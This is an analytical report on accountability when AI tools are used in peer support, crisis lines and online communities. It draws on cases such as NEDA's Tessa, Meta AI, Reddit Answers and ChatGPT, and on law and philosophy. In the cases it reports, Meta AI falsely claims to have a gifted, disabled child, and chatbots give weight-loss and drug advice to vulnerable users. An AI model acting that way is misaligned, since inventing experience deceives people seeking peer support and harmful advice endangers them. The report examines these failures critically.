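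NEDA's vice-president, Lauren Smolar, described the organisation's stated worry to NPR, in remarks quoted by TechTarget. She said that the volunteers had no crisis training and that "we really can't accept that kind of responsibility". The helpline's paid staff had been organising a union. Their statement, in Tech Workers Coalition's *Chatbots Can’t Care Like We Do* (2023), accused NEDA of breaking labour law, eliminating their jobs and replacing them with a chatbot. NEDA denied trying to break the union. Thompson later said that closing the helpline and promoting Tessa were separate decisions that people had conflated.

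Gizmodo reported that NEDA funded Tessa's creation in 2018 under the guidance of the researchers Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and C. Barr Taylor. The original version, which they tested, could only choose from a limited set of prewritten replies. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had avoided a less restricted design because AI was not ready for these patients. The company Cass operated the chatbot for NEDA free of charge.

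In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and it soon gave her advice on losing weight. She posted about it on social media and sent NEDA screenshots. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving them.

Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told Michigan Public that the company had upgraded Tessa in 2022 with a question-and-answer feature that could compose new replies using generative AI. Rauws and Thompson disagree about what NEDA knew. Rauws said the change was part of NEDA's contract. Thompson said that Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it.

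Two earlier complaints complicate Thompson's account, though they don't settle the matter. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders charity, reported that Tessa had told her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. NEDA passed on her screenshots, and the text soon disappeared. Rauws said that in early 2023 NEDA notified Cass about another reply that fell outside its guidelines, and that this one came from the generative feature. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, someone at NEDA saw such a reply months before Maxwell did, but may not have known that it came from a new kind of software.

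The snack advice is in some ways the stranger episode, because nobody acknowledged writing it even though Tessa was supposed to contain only approved sentences. Rauws said it was part of Tessa's prewritten text and had nothing to do with generative AI, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it. The contract, the upgrade notices and a history of changes to the scripts should together show who agreed to what, but the public has only the two sides' statements to reporters.

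Both NEDA and Cass apologised. NEDA had closed its staffed helpline only weeks earlier, partly to avoid responsibility for what volunteers said, and it now had to answer for a chatbot. To its credit, it could switch Tessa off quickly once it decided to, but neither it nor Cass had caught the weight-loss advice before an outsider did. On a staffed helpline, a colleague or supervisor might at least have overheard it.

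### A model that a platform adds to a group

In April 2024 a parent in a private Facebook group asked other families about their experience of New York's school programmes for gifted children. The parent's child was "2e", meaning both academically gifted and disabled. The top-ranked comment came from Meta AI, a chatbot belonging to Facebook's owner. 404 Media reported in *Facebook’s AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child* that the comment began "I have a child who is also 2e" and then praised a particular school. After members objected, the chatbot generated an apology, and the comments later disappeared.

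Meta AI could join a Facebook group's conversation without anyone in the group inviting it. According to Facebook's help page, cited in an Associated Press report in Newsday, it would join if someone asked it to or if a question went unanswered for an hour. An hour's silence is ordinary in a support group, particularly at night, when the right person to answer may be asleep. The group's administrators could turn the chatbot off, but they had to know about it first. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said he was unaware of the exchange. Meta said in a statement that the technology was new and might not always return the response the company intended.

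Moderators on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of forums on particular subjects, could neither turn off AI answers in their forums nor flag dangerous ones, according to Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin*. In October 2025, Reddit's app showed a user of the forum r/FamilyMedicine links to "Related Answers" from the company's AI tool, Reddit Answers. 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* reported that one answer, on managing pain without opioids, suggested kratom, a herbal drug that American regulators warn against. When the user asked the tool about heroin, its answer drew on a post recommending the drug for chronic pain. Moderators of other health forums also complained about the feature.

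Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025) reproduces a post in which the person who reported the problem worried that readers would mistake the answers for advice endorsed by the forum. That seems likely, since the links appeared beneath the forum's own posts. The moderators put a notice at the top of the page telling every member to disregard the tool. Reddit then stopped showing related answers on sensitive topics beside conversations, but did not say which topics or give moderators a way to opt out. The volunteer moderators normally remove dangerous posts, but here they could only warn members about the platform's own product.

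r/FamilyMedicine is not a peer-support group, and the reports identify nobody who followed the advice. The Facebook group is closer, because the parent had asked specifically for other parents' experience. A wrong opening hour can come from anyone, but a false claim to have raised a disabled child undermines the reason people join such a group at all.

In *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of claim in support for people who care for relatives with dementia. They took posts from two online communities, Reddit's r/Alzheimers and the Alzheimer's Association's ALZConnected, prompted three language models to answer them as a peer would, and compared the answers with human members' replies. First-person singular pronouns such as "I" and "my" made up about 4.2 per cent of the words in the human replies, against 1.7 per cent for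 Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, 0.9 per cent for Google's MedGemma and 0.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The human replies also contained at least twice as much language about the past as the models' answers.

The researchers then read 1,000 human replies and 637 from the models to see how each used personal stories. Human members told stories to explain what they had learned about choosing a care home, to admit they had felt the same guilt, or to warn of a danger they had discovered too late. The models offered similar reassurance but seldom told stories. GPT-4o-mini tended to write that "many caregivers share these feelings", while MedGemma mostly reflected the person's emotions back. Sentences such as "I've been in similar situations" came mainly from LLaMA.

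These were small models, prompted to sound like peers, so the study can't show how often a current commercial chatbot would make such a claim. It does suggest the problem is avoidable, since two of the three models mostly gave support without inventing a past. Goel and colleagues recommend that such systems use real caregivers' stories with a clear source, and direct people to human peers when they need someone with experience.

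Invented experience can also reach a user through a human supporter. One participant in the TalkLife trial complained that the suggestions would "consistently assume I've been through the same thing". A tired volunteer who accepted such a suggestion would be telling the lie themselves, and the user would have no reason to suspect that a model had written it.

### A confidant that the human helpers cannot see

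Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked as a public health policy analyst, died by suicide in early February 2025. She had a therapist, a close friend and parents who knew she was anxious and sleeping badly. By late November she had used the word depression, but none of them knew she was suicidal. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts how, months later, her friend asked to see her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which had been playing a therapist called Harry.

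The people supporting Rottenberg could each act only on what she told them. She had chosen the chatbot herself and could see what it wrote. No charity or clinic had recommended it, so no organisation had taken on the job of checking it or connecting it with her other help. OpenAI ran the service and could change how the model behaved, but NPR does not report that anyone at the company read the conversations while she was alive.

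ChatGPT did suggest that she contact 988, the American suicide and crisis line, but it is unclear whether she did. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. She may be right, but no one can know from her daughter's chats what she would have told her friend or therapist without it, and people hid suicidal thoughts from those close to them long before chatbots existed. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a connection to a person trained to assess the risk, and that these tools do not provide it.

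Nothing in NPR's account suggests that the therapist, the friend or the parents failed Thompson's condition that ignorance must be neither deliberate nor negligent. The condition is harder to apply to a company whose servers held the conversation but whose staff may never have looked at it. Other bereaved families have sued AI companies. Rottenberg's parents decided not to, and Reiley, a journalist, has told the story publicly to press the industry to change. OpenAI described its current safeguards to NPR, but that description doesn't explain what happened in this case.

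Only a small share of ChatGPT users are in Rottenberg's position, but the total is large. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15 per cent of its users each week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR calculated that this would be more than 1.35 million people a week, based on OpenAI's figure of 900 million users. Many of them presumably have a friend or relative who would want to know.

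### A route from the chatbot to a friend

OpenAI began offering such a connection on 7 May 2026, in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The feature is optional and lets an adult name someone for the company to notify if the user seems to be in serious danger. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a help page that the company has since updated, sets out the steps:

1. The user opens the settings and names one adult, who must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea. An email address is compulsory and a phone number optional.
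2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has one week to accept. If they decline or do nothing, the feature stays off and the user can ask someone else.
3. Automated systems monitor the user's conversations for signs of a serious risk of suicide. If they detect one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and encourages the user to get in touch with them first.
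4. A small team of trained people reviews the case and decides whether the danger appears serious. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think it does, the contact receives a short notice by email, text message, WhatsApp or the app. It explains that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks them to check in, but includes no part of the conversation.

This hand-off deliberately leaves out most of the information. The reviewers may have read the conversation, but the contact makes the call, knowing little more than that something worrying was said. OpenAI gives privacy as the reason, and it is a good one, because many people would never name a friend who might receive transcripts. But without the details, the contact can't judge how urgent the situation is, or notice that the reviewers have missed something a friend would recognise.

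OpenAI describes the contact's responsibility in slightly different ways. The sample notice says that the contact is "not responsible for keeping them safe". OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* repeats this in its list of questions, but further up the page it gives the weaker assurance that the contact is "not solely responsible". The page also sensibly advises contacts to ask plainly about suicide, to try other routes if the person does not answer, and to call the emergency services if the danger seems immediate. A contact who was asleep when the notice arrived may still find little comfort in the disclaimer, and a company's help page cannot settle what a court would decide about anyone's legal duties.

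The user can remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw. Reviewers can stop a notice they think is mistaken. But if the automated monitoring fails and a notice that should have been sent isn't, nobody outside OpenAI can easily find out, because the contact has nothing to ask about. The company says that the feature is not an emergency service and that no system is perfect, but it does not say who would explain a missed warning to the contact or the family.

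OpenAI has changed some details since May. The original announcement referred to conversations about self-harm, but the help page now refers to suicide, and OpenAI can now also reach contacts through WhatsApp. It is not clear whether the narrower wording reflects a change in what the systems look for. The company was already alerting parents with linked accounts when it detected acute distress in a teenager. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* that in July the company also began notifying parents of teenagers who had broken its rules on violence.

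A larger difficulty is that people have to know about Trusted Contact before they need it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) reported that neither its reporter, her editor nor several other users had ever seen the feature mentioned. A colleague who opened a new account did not hear about it either. When she asked the voice version of ChatGPT, it first answered that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature did not yet work with voice and that the typed version "may" suggest it to someone in distress. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no figures.

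Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist whose charity runs peer-support groups for people with suicidal thoughts, told NPR that members had asked for such a feature, which would let them choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, was less sure about people who have never told anyone about such thoughts. They often believe they are a burden and may not want to nominate somebody to worry about them. Rottenberg, who told none of the people close to her, might have been one of them, though nobody can know whether she would have used the feature.

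The table shows the arrangements at the time of the recorded cases. It omits the TalkLife trial because no one in distress received the replies, and it lists the two platforms separately because only Facebook's administrators had a switch.

| Where the model sits | Who chose it | Who could see its output | Who could stop it | Who answered afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts for supporters (Koko, 2022) | Koko; each helper chose whether to use a draft | The helper, then the recipient | The helper for one message, Koko for all | Koko's co-founder, to the press |
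| Supporters use it unasked (Crisis Text Line, reported 2025) | Individual volunteers | The volunteer; the texter saw only what the volunteer sent | In practice, the volunteer | Nobody, as far as the public record shows |
| Replaces a helpline (NEDA's Tessa, 2023) | NEDA chose Tessa; Cass added the generative feature | The user; NEDA and Cass when someone complained | NEDA and Cass | Both apologised, but disagreed about who knew |
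| Joins a group (Meta AI, 2024) | Meta | Members of the group | Meta and the group's administrators | Meta, in a general statement |
| Appears beside a forum's posts (Reddit Answers, 2025) | Reddit | Readers and moderators | Reddit only | Reddit, by changing where answers appeared |
| Private confidant (Sophie Rottenberg, died 2025) | Rottenberg | Rottenberg; OpenAI's systems processed it | Rottenberg by leaving, OpenAI by changing the service | OpenAI described its safeguards in general; no lawsuit by the family |
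| Between the user and a friend (Trusted Contact, 2026) | OpenAI built it; the user opts in and names the contact | The user and, in flagged cases, reviewers; the contact sees only the notice | The user, the contact or the reviewers | No publicly reported case of a missed or mistaken notice |

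## The view that the supporter or the service organisation answers

When a model drafts a reply and a volunteer sends it, the user usually sees only the volunteer and the charity's name. If something went wrong, many people would first ask whether the volunteer or the charity was responsible, and some would consider no one else. On one version of this view, the human who approved the message or received the alert should answer for what followed. On another, the service organisation should, because it decided how its supporters would work. The two versions can lead to the same conclusion about a careless volunteer, but they differ when a volunteer did exactly what the charity taught and still missed a warning.

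### The person who pressed send

In the night chat, Daniel was the last person who could have stopped the reply. Nobody at the model company was reading the conversation, and the draft could have no effect until somebody sent it. Daniel changed it in two places, so he had evidently read it and found the rest acceptable.

Supporters may also know things that a software company can't test for. One specialist in New Jersey told Peng and colleagues that advice to get eight hours of sleep is no use to someone worried about where they will sleep that night. A supporter who knows the person would notice this at once. This applies less to the night chat, where Daniel and the woman were strangers, but he could still have read her own words. They were a short scroll away, and Joan found the line about the sister when she looked. Under Thompson's test, ignorance excuses only if it is not negligent,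 so the summary's omission may not excuse Daniel.

Supporters often want to make the final decision, too. The New Jersey participants thought decisions should stay with the specialists, partly so it was clear who was accountable, and the supporters Sim and Choo interviewed in Singapore felt much the same. It is hard for supporters to insist on making the final decision and then deny responsibility for it. Illinois already holds licensed therapists fully responsible for the AI output they use, though its law exempts peer support.

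### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to this view takes its name from *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

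One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to pilots who were more used to monitoring the plane than flying it. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

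Elish thinks the rules encourage this kind of reporting. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and that wording has not changed for decades, although software now does most of the flying. An autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a set time to take over. If the hand-off itself causes the problem, the software still counts as having worked, so the failure is treated as the pilot's.

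She found a similar pattern in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and running it disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the safety driver, whose job was to watch and take over. Police believed the driver had been streaming a television programme. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

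Daniel's job is more like the safety driver's than like ordinary listening. He oversees a tool that is usually right and has to notice when it isn't. Elish cites research showing that people's awareness tends to fall as automation increases, and that their skills fade. A volunteer who has read two hundred good summaries will probably read the next one less suspiciously than the first.

Elish does not claim that operators are blameless, and the pilots did make a fatal mistake. She studies how Americans perceive blame, not who is legally liable. She also does not think every automated system has a crumple zone. After the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, plaintiffs and journalists blamed the machine and its manufacturer, partly because the publicity followed months of inquiry and partly because the technicians had no way to tell that the machine had malfunctioned.

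So far, public blame in peer-support cases has fallen on organisations, which is closer to what happened with the Therac-25 than with Flight 447. Critics of Koko blamed the company, even though other users had sent the drafts, and critics of Tessa blamed NEDA and Cass. No volunteer seems to have been publicly blamed for a model's mistake. That is some reassurance, but most of these cases had no supporter between the model and the user, and the news would not report a charity quietly dropping a volunteer from the rota.

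### What the New Jersey specialists expected

The New Jersey specialists feared a less public kind of blame, that of becoming "the face of the mistake", as Peng and colleagues put it. Service users would try the tool because they trusted the specialist showing it to them, so a bad answer would damage their trust in both the tool and the specialist. One specialist predicted that a hallucinated response would "a hundred percent lessen the trust" between the two people. Specialists help mainly through this relationship, so losing it could leave them unable to help that person, even if nobody complained or sued.

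They had some reason to expect mistakes. One participant had asked a model about a housing authority and received two wrong web addresses, a street address that did not seem to exist and a dead phone number. As the researchers point out, the person who spends a morning trying to use those details is the one directly harmed. The specialist then has to explain the mistake.

Peng and colleagues ran nine workshops and two individual interviews by video, most about an hour long, on a tool that did not yet exist. The organisation had committed to exploring such a tool before the workshops began, so the participants mainly discussed how to use one safely. Nobody has yet measured how service users divide the blame after a real error.

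### What a supporter would need

A supporter could still fairly answer for a draft under the right conditions. *Article 26* of the EU's AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It is doubtful that the rule covers peer support, but it works well as a test of whether it is fair to hold a supporter responsible.

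The list omits time, which probably matters most. Replies at Koko came much faster with the drafts, but a charity that praises volunteers for speed largely determines how carefully they read. The supporter also needs to see the user's own messages on the same screen as the summary. Training should include examples of what the tool tends to leave out. One New Jersey specialist suggested treating each output as a hypothesis and checking it against the person's circumstances.

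The power to refuse also has to be real. Specialists in the study wanted to be able to approve, rewrite or ignore any suggestion, and wanted service users to be able to opt out altogether. A volunteer who is allowed to ignore the summaries but falls behind everyone else by doing so has little choice. Participants also asked for an agreed procedure for when the tool fails, in which the specialist admits the error, explains it, and works out a correction with the person affected. That would let a supporter account for a mistake without pretending that they alone had made it.

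By this standard, Daniel's responsibility depends on what the charity asked of him and whether it gave him time to do it. Eleven messages take perhaps a minute to read. If the charity had trained him to read them and left him time to do it, he should at least have to explain to its managers why he didn't. If its handbook told him to work from the summaries, he was following instructions when he skimmed.

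Even a well-supported volunteer can't easily learn how often the tool fails. Suppose it leaves an important line out of one chat summary in 500. A volunteer who takes ten chats a month would get a faulty summary about once every four years, and might not notice that anything was missing. A charity that handles 100 chats a night would get one about every five nights, and someone there could find the pattern by comparing a sample of summaries with the original messages.

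### The argument from control and benefit

That difference in what each can find out is one reason to look to the organisation. The full argument has several steps:

1. The organisation chose to use the model and can stop using it.
2. It designed the hand-offs, including who checks a summary, who raises an alarm and how one shift passes a chat to the next.
3. It can prepare for failure in ways a supporter can't, by testing the tool, training people and buying insurance.
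4. It presents the service as its own and benefits from it through reputation, funding or cheaper work.
5. Whoever controls a risk and benefits from taking it should answer when somebody is harmed.
6. The organisation should therefore answer to the user, even if no supporter was at fault.

The last step goes further than vicarious liability. If Daniel behaved reasonably, the charity would not be vicariously liable, because a model cannot commit a wrong in his place. Under this argument, the charity would still answer for its own decisions.

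Its first premise holds in the night chat, where the charity switched the tools on, but not everywhere. NEDA chose Tessa but says it never agreed to the feature that composed new replies. When a volunteer pastes a conversation into ChatGPT, the volunteer has chosen the tool, and the charity may have forbidden it. The charity could reduce the temptation with a clear rule and an approved tool, but it has little control over what volunteers open in another browser window.

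The premise about hand-offs is harder to dispute. Joan's assumption that Daniel had raised the alarm had nothing to do with the quality of the model. A rule requiring departing volunteers to say whether anyone has raised an alarm would probably have exposed her mistake, and only the charity could have made that rule for everyone.

Insurance would let the charity spread the cost of a rare injury over many years and many policyholders. This is a sound reason for the charity, rather than Daniel, to pay, but only if its policy covers the harm, and some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by generative AI.

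Benefit seems the weakest part of the argument for holding the organisation responsible. A business that automates its helpdesk keeps the savings, while a charity that answers more people each night passes most of the gain to its users. Someone who holds this view can reply that the organisation's responsibility rests mainly on its control. If a charity's van hits a pedestrian because nobody maintained the brakes, we don't usually excuse the charity just because the van was delivering free meals.

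### The airline that blamed its chatbot

The Civil Resolution Tribunal in Canada applied similar reasoning to a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare six days after the death. Air Canada would not refund the difference, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

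The tribunal treated this as a claim for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the company made the statement carelessly, that relying on it was reasonable, and that the reliance caused a loss. Air Canada owed the duty of care because Moffatt was its customer.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, thought this amounted to saying that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered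 Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. Moffatt did not need to know who had built it, or why it was wrong, to recover the money. For an injured user, this is perhaps the greatest advantage of making the organisation answer for the harm. The organisation can settle with its suppliers afterwards who was to blame.

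Still, a small claim over air fares gives this view only limited support. Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other lawyers, called the case "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially, though he expected many similar cases. The airline also defended itself poorly and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. A charity that helps people free of charge has no commercial relationship with them, so a court would have to base the duty on something else, such as the charity's undertaking to help.

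The Air Canada ruling fits Tessa better than the night chat, because NEDA used Tessa to communicate directly with users, much as Air Canada used its chatbot. The woman in the night chat never saw the summary, so the charity made no false statement to her through it. Her lawyers would have to argue instead that the charity ran the service carelessly, which needs more evidence.

### Togetherall's promise of clinical oversight

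Togetherall, a company that runs an anonymous online peer-support community, accepts a good deal of this responsibility in its own publicity. Its *AI in digital mental health* argues that AI "cannot be held accountable" and that services for people in distress therefore need mental health professionals who can act. The company says that more than 50 licensed clinicians oversee the community round the clock, looking for warning signs, intervening, and working with crisis services when necessary. It also uses AI, for example to identify trends and support the clinicians.

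Licensed clinicians usually answer to a licensing body as well as their employer, and that body can question them and take away their right to practise. This gives Togetherall a stronger claim to accountability than a charity with only a handbook. But the article also advertises the service, and it does not report how many members one clinician watches at a time or how often a warning goes unnoticed. The night chat also had a human overseer, who could call an ambulance but had forty chats and a blank screen. A clinician in that position would be better trained than the volunteer moderator but almost as likely to miss the woman's message.

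### What European law asks of deployers

The AI Act is the clearest attempt to set out an organisation's duties. Under Article 26, a deployer of a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, provide competent oversight and monitor the system. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk must stop using it and inform the supplier and the authorities. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. A charity that did all this could at least give an injured user a proper explanation.

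These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI that falls under product safety laws, such as those on medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Most peer-support tools will probably remain outside the high-risk rules even then. The closest category in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) covers systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending emergency services, or triage emergency patients. Software that drafts or summarises messages does none of these. A tool that ranked users by danger so that a moderator could decide who needs an ambulance first would come much closer, and a charity using one should take legal advice.

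Another high-risk category covers systems that public authorities, or bodies acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential services. The European Commission gives the example of software that allocates limited hours of home care. Software that uses anonymised data to match people with suitable public support services is not high-risk, provided it doesn't evaluate eligibility. A European version of the New Jersey tool would probably not be high-risk either if it only suggested services to a specialist.

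The Act also has rules on emotion recognition, which may cover software that detects distress in the sound of a caller's voice but don't seem to cover software that analyses only typed words. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines emotion recognition systems as ones that infer emotions from biometric data. Putting a volunteer in charge of a system would not change its category. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the draft guidelines treat human involvement as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a way to avoid the rules.

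Two lighter duties already apply. Deployers must take measures to support AI literacy (enough knowledge to use the system sensibly) among staff and others who operate it on their behalf. That wording appears to include volunteers, but since July the Act has stated that deployers need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Rules on telling people when they are talking to a chatbot have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cooley, another law firm. These would matter for a chatbot like Tessa, but they seem not to require the charity to tell the woman that a model drafted what Daniel sent, because she was talking to Daniel.

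### A charity that cannot inspect the model

Suppose the charity that runs the night chat has two paid staff and no one who understands language models. The charity can't inspect how the summariser works, and the platform that rents the tool out may not be able to either.

The charity can test the summariser without understanding how it works. Before switching it on, a member of staff could write twenty invented conversations, hide a goodbye in each, and count how many appear in the summaries, then repeat the test every month. The charity could also insist that volunteers see the original messages, and ask the platform for notice before it changes the model. A contributor to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists "That is the vendor's job" among the mistakes organisations make about their duties under Article 26. A small charity could easily make the same mistake, even though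 it can take all of these steps.

The charity could not prevent every failure. The platform might replace the model the day after a successful test, or its alert software might fail for a reason that only its engineers can find. If the charity had taken every sensible precaution, a claim based on carelessness would probably fail. Under the argument from control and benefit, the charity would still have to pay, which is too much to require when it did not control the platform's software. It should still explain to the woman what it chose, what it tested and what it was unable to check. It can do that even if it has little money and was not at fault.

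Holding Daniel responsible instead would make things worse, because he knows less about the tool than the charity does, has less money, and can't demand anything from the platform.

### A friend who receives the alert

A friend named as a ChatGPT user's Trusted Contact is a harder case for both versions of this view. The friend may know the user better than anyone at OpenAI does and, once the notice arrives, may be the last person able to act. These are two of the main reasons for holding Daniel responsible. But the friend approved no message, cannot see the conversation, and has only a help page for training. Of the things a supporter would need, the friend clearly has only the power to refuse, by declining or leaving the role.

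The friend can still bear some moral responsibility. Most of us would think it wrong to read the notice and ignore it because of a quarrel. But if a friend who can't see the messages rings, hears "I'm fine" and believes it, blaming them would be much like blaming an operator at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant. Operators there shut off emergency pumps in 1979 after misjudging how much cooling water was in the system, and Elish notes that the control room had no gauge that showed the level directly.

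The AI Act would not put a deployer's duties on the friend. It exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, as Osborne Clarke's text shows, and someone who receives a text message is hardly using the system.

No charity or other service organisation recruited the friend, trained them or wrote the notice, so there is none to answer in the friend's place. OpenAI built the model and is the only organisation that chose it, designed the hand-off and presents the service as its own.

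## The view that the company behind the model answers

When members of the Facebook group for gifted, disabled children objected to Meta AI's comment, the chatbot generated an apology that bound nobody. A language model has no money to pay damages and no legal standing as a defendant, and a person or company has to carry out any consequence a forum imposes on it. It can produce a fluent explanation of why it left a line out of a summary, but that explanation is newly generated text and may have little to do with what happened inside the software. A US federal appeals court reasoned similarly about hacking in August 2026. According to Techdirt's *negligence* page, the court held that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" that federal law forbids, though it is difficult to work out which person.

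### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes there is no such person. His argument concerns machines that learn, and runs roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they have control over it, which requires knowing how it will behave and being able to influence it.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manufacturer decides what it does, and an operator who understands it and chooses to use it takes over responsibility for the results.
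3. A learning machine follows rules that nobody wrote. It derives them from examples or experience, and neither its maker nor its operator can always predict what they will produce.
4. Some of its actions are therefore outside anyone's control.
5. It would be unjust to hold the maker or the operator responsible for those actions, and nobody else is available.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

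The third premise describes language models fairly well. No engineer wrote an instruction to omit a goodbye to a sister. But Matthias was largely concerned with machines that keep learning while people use them, and a commercial language model usually doesn't change between releases. Its maker can test the same model that customers will use, though not in every possible conversation.

The usual reply rejects the first premise. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argues that whether a gap appears depends on human choices, not on how complex the technology is. People decide what to build, when it is good enough to release, and who must answer for it. A company may know that some summaries will omit a warning without being able to predict which ones, and Thompson's test for executives requires no more foresight than that. Similarly, the law has long held that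 people who keep wild animals, such as tigers, are generally liable for injuries the animals cause, however unpredictable the animals are.

Matthias may still be right about blame. If the model company tested the summariser thoroughly and told buyers about its weaknesses, perhaps nobody deserves blame for this omission. The company would still have to explain why it decided to sell the summariser, and liability doesn't always require blame.

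### What the company can do that the others can't

The charity can test the summariser on invented conversations, but it can't repair the model. The company that trained it can run the same test on a hundred thousand conversations, find out what sort of message the summaries leave out, retrain the model, and send the improvement to every customer.

One defect can also affect many networks at once. If 300 charities each handled 100 chats a night, the error rate supposed earlier, one chat in 500, would produce about 60 faulty summaries a night in total. Each charity might miss its share or attribute it to bad luck. It makes more sense for one company to look for the fault than for 300 charities to look separately.

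A company that hosts its own chatbot can also stop one person from using it. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked after his former girlfriend said ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). The people around him could not have locked the account themselves.

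Another argument for this view is that the company can spread the cost of harm. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), a case about a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand, Justice Roger Traynor of the Supreme Court of California argued that an injury may overwhelm the person who suffers it, while the manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost among the public. If a model company paid one award of $5 million for every billion summaries, it would need to add half a cent to the price of each. Charities would pay some of that increase, but they could plan for it. This works only if the company can pay. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

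These arguments weaken when the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are free to download. If the platform runs such a model on its own servers, the company that trained it can't see how it performs there, lock an account or withdraw a faulty version. The platform can replace or retrain the model, so most of the case for holding the model company liable applies to the platform.

### Product liability

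Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries that defective products cause. Under strict product liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. American courts recognise three kinds of defect: manufacturing defects, where one item is made wrong; design defects, where the whole product line is unsafe; and failures to warn. Design defects and failures to warn matter most for language models.

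California has two tests for a design defect. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* rely on this idea. The second test weighs the design's risks against its benefits and considers whether a safer alternative was feasible. It would probably suit the night chat better, since few people have settled expectations about summarisers. The woman's lawyers could propose a summariser that copies word for word any sentence that might refer to death or farewell. The company could answer that such a tool would also copy many harmless goodbyes, and that volunteers would learn to skip the copied sentences.

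A manufacturer must also warn users about dangers that it knows or should know of and that they would not recognise themselves. A charity would learn what to check from a warning that the tool tends to lose single lines from long, rambling conversations, but very little from a general notice that AI can make mistakes. When a supplier sells to a business, American courts sometimes let it warn the buyer and rely on the buyer to tell everyone else, if that reliance is reasonable. It might be easier to justify relying on a platform with engineers than on a charity with two paid staff.

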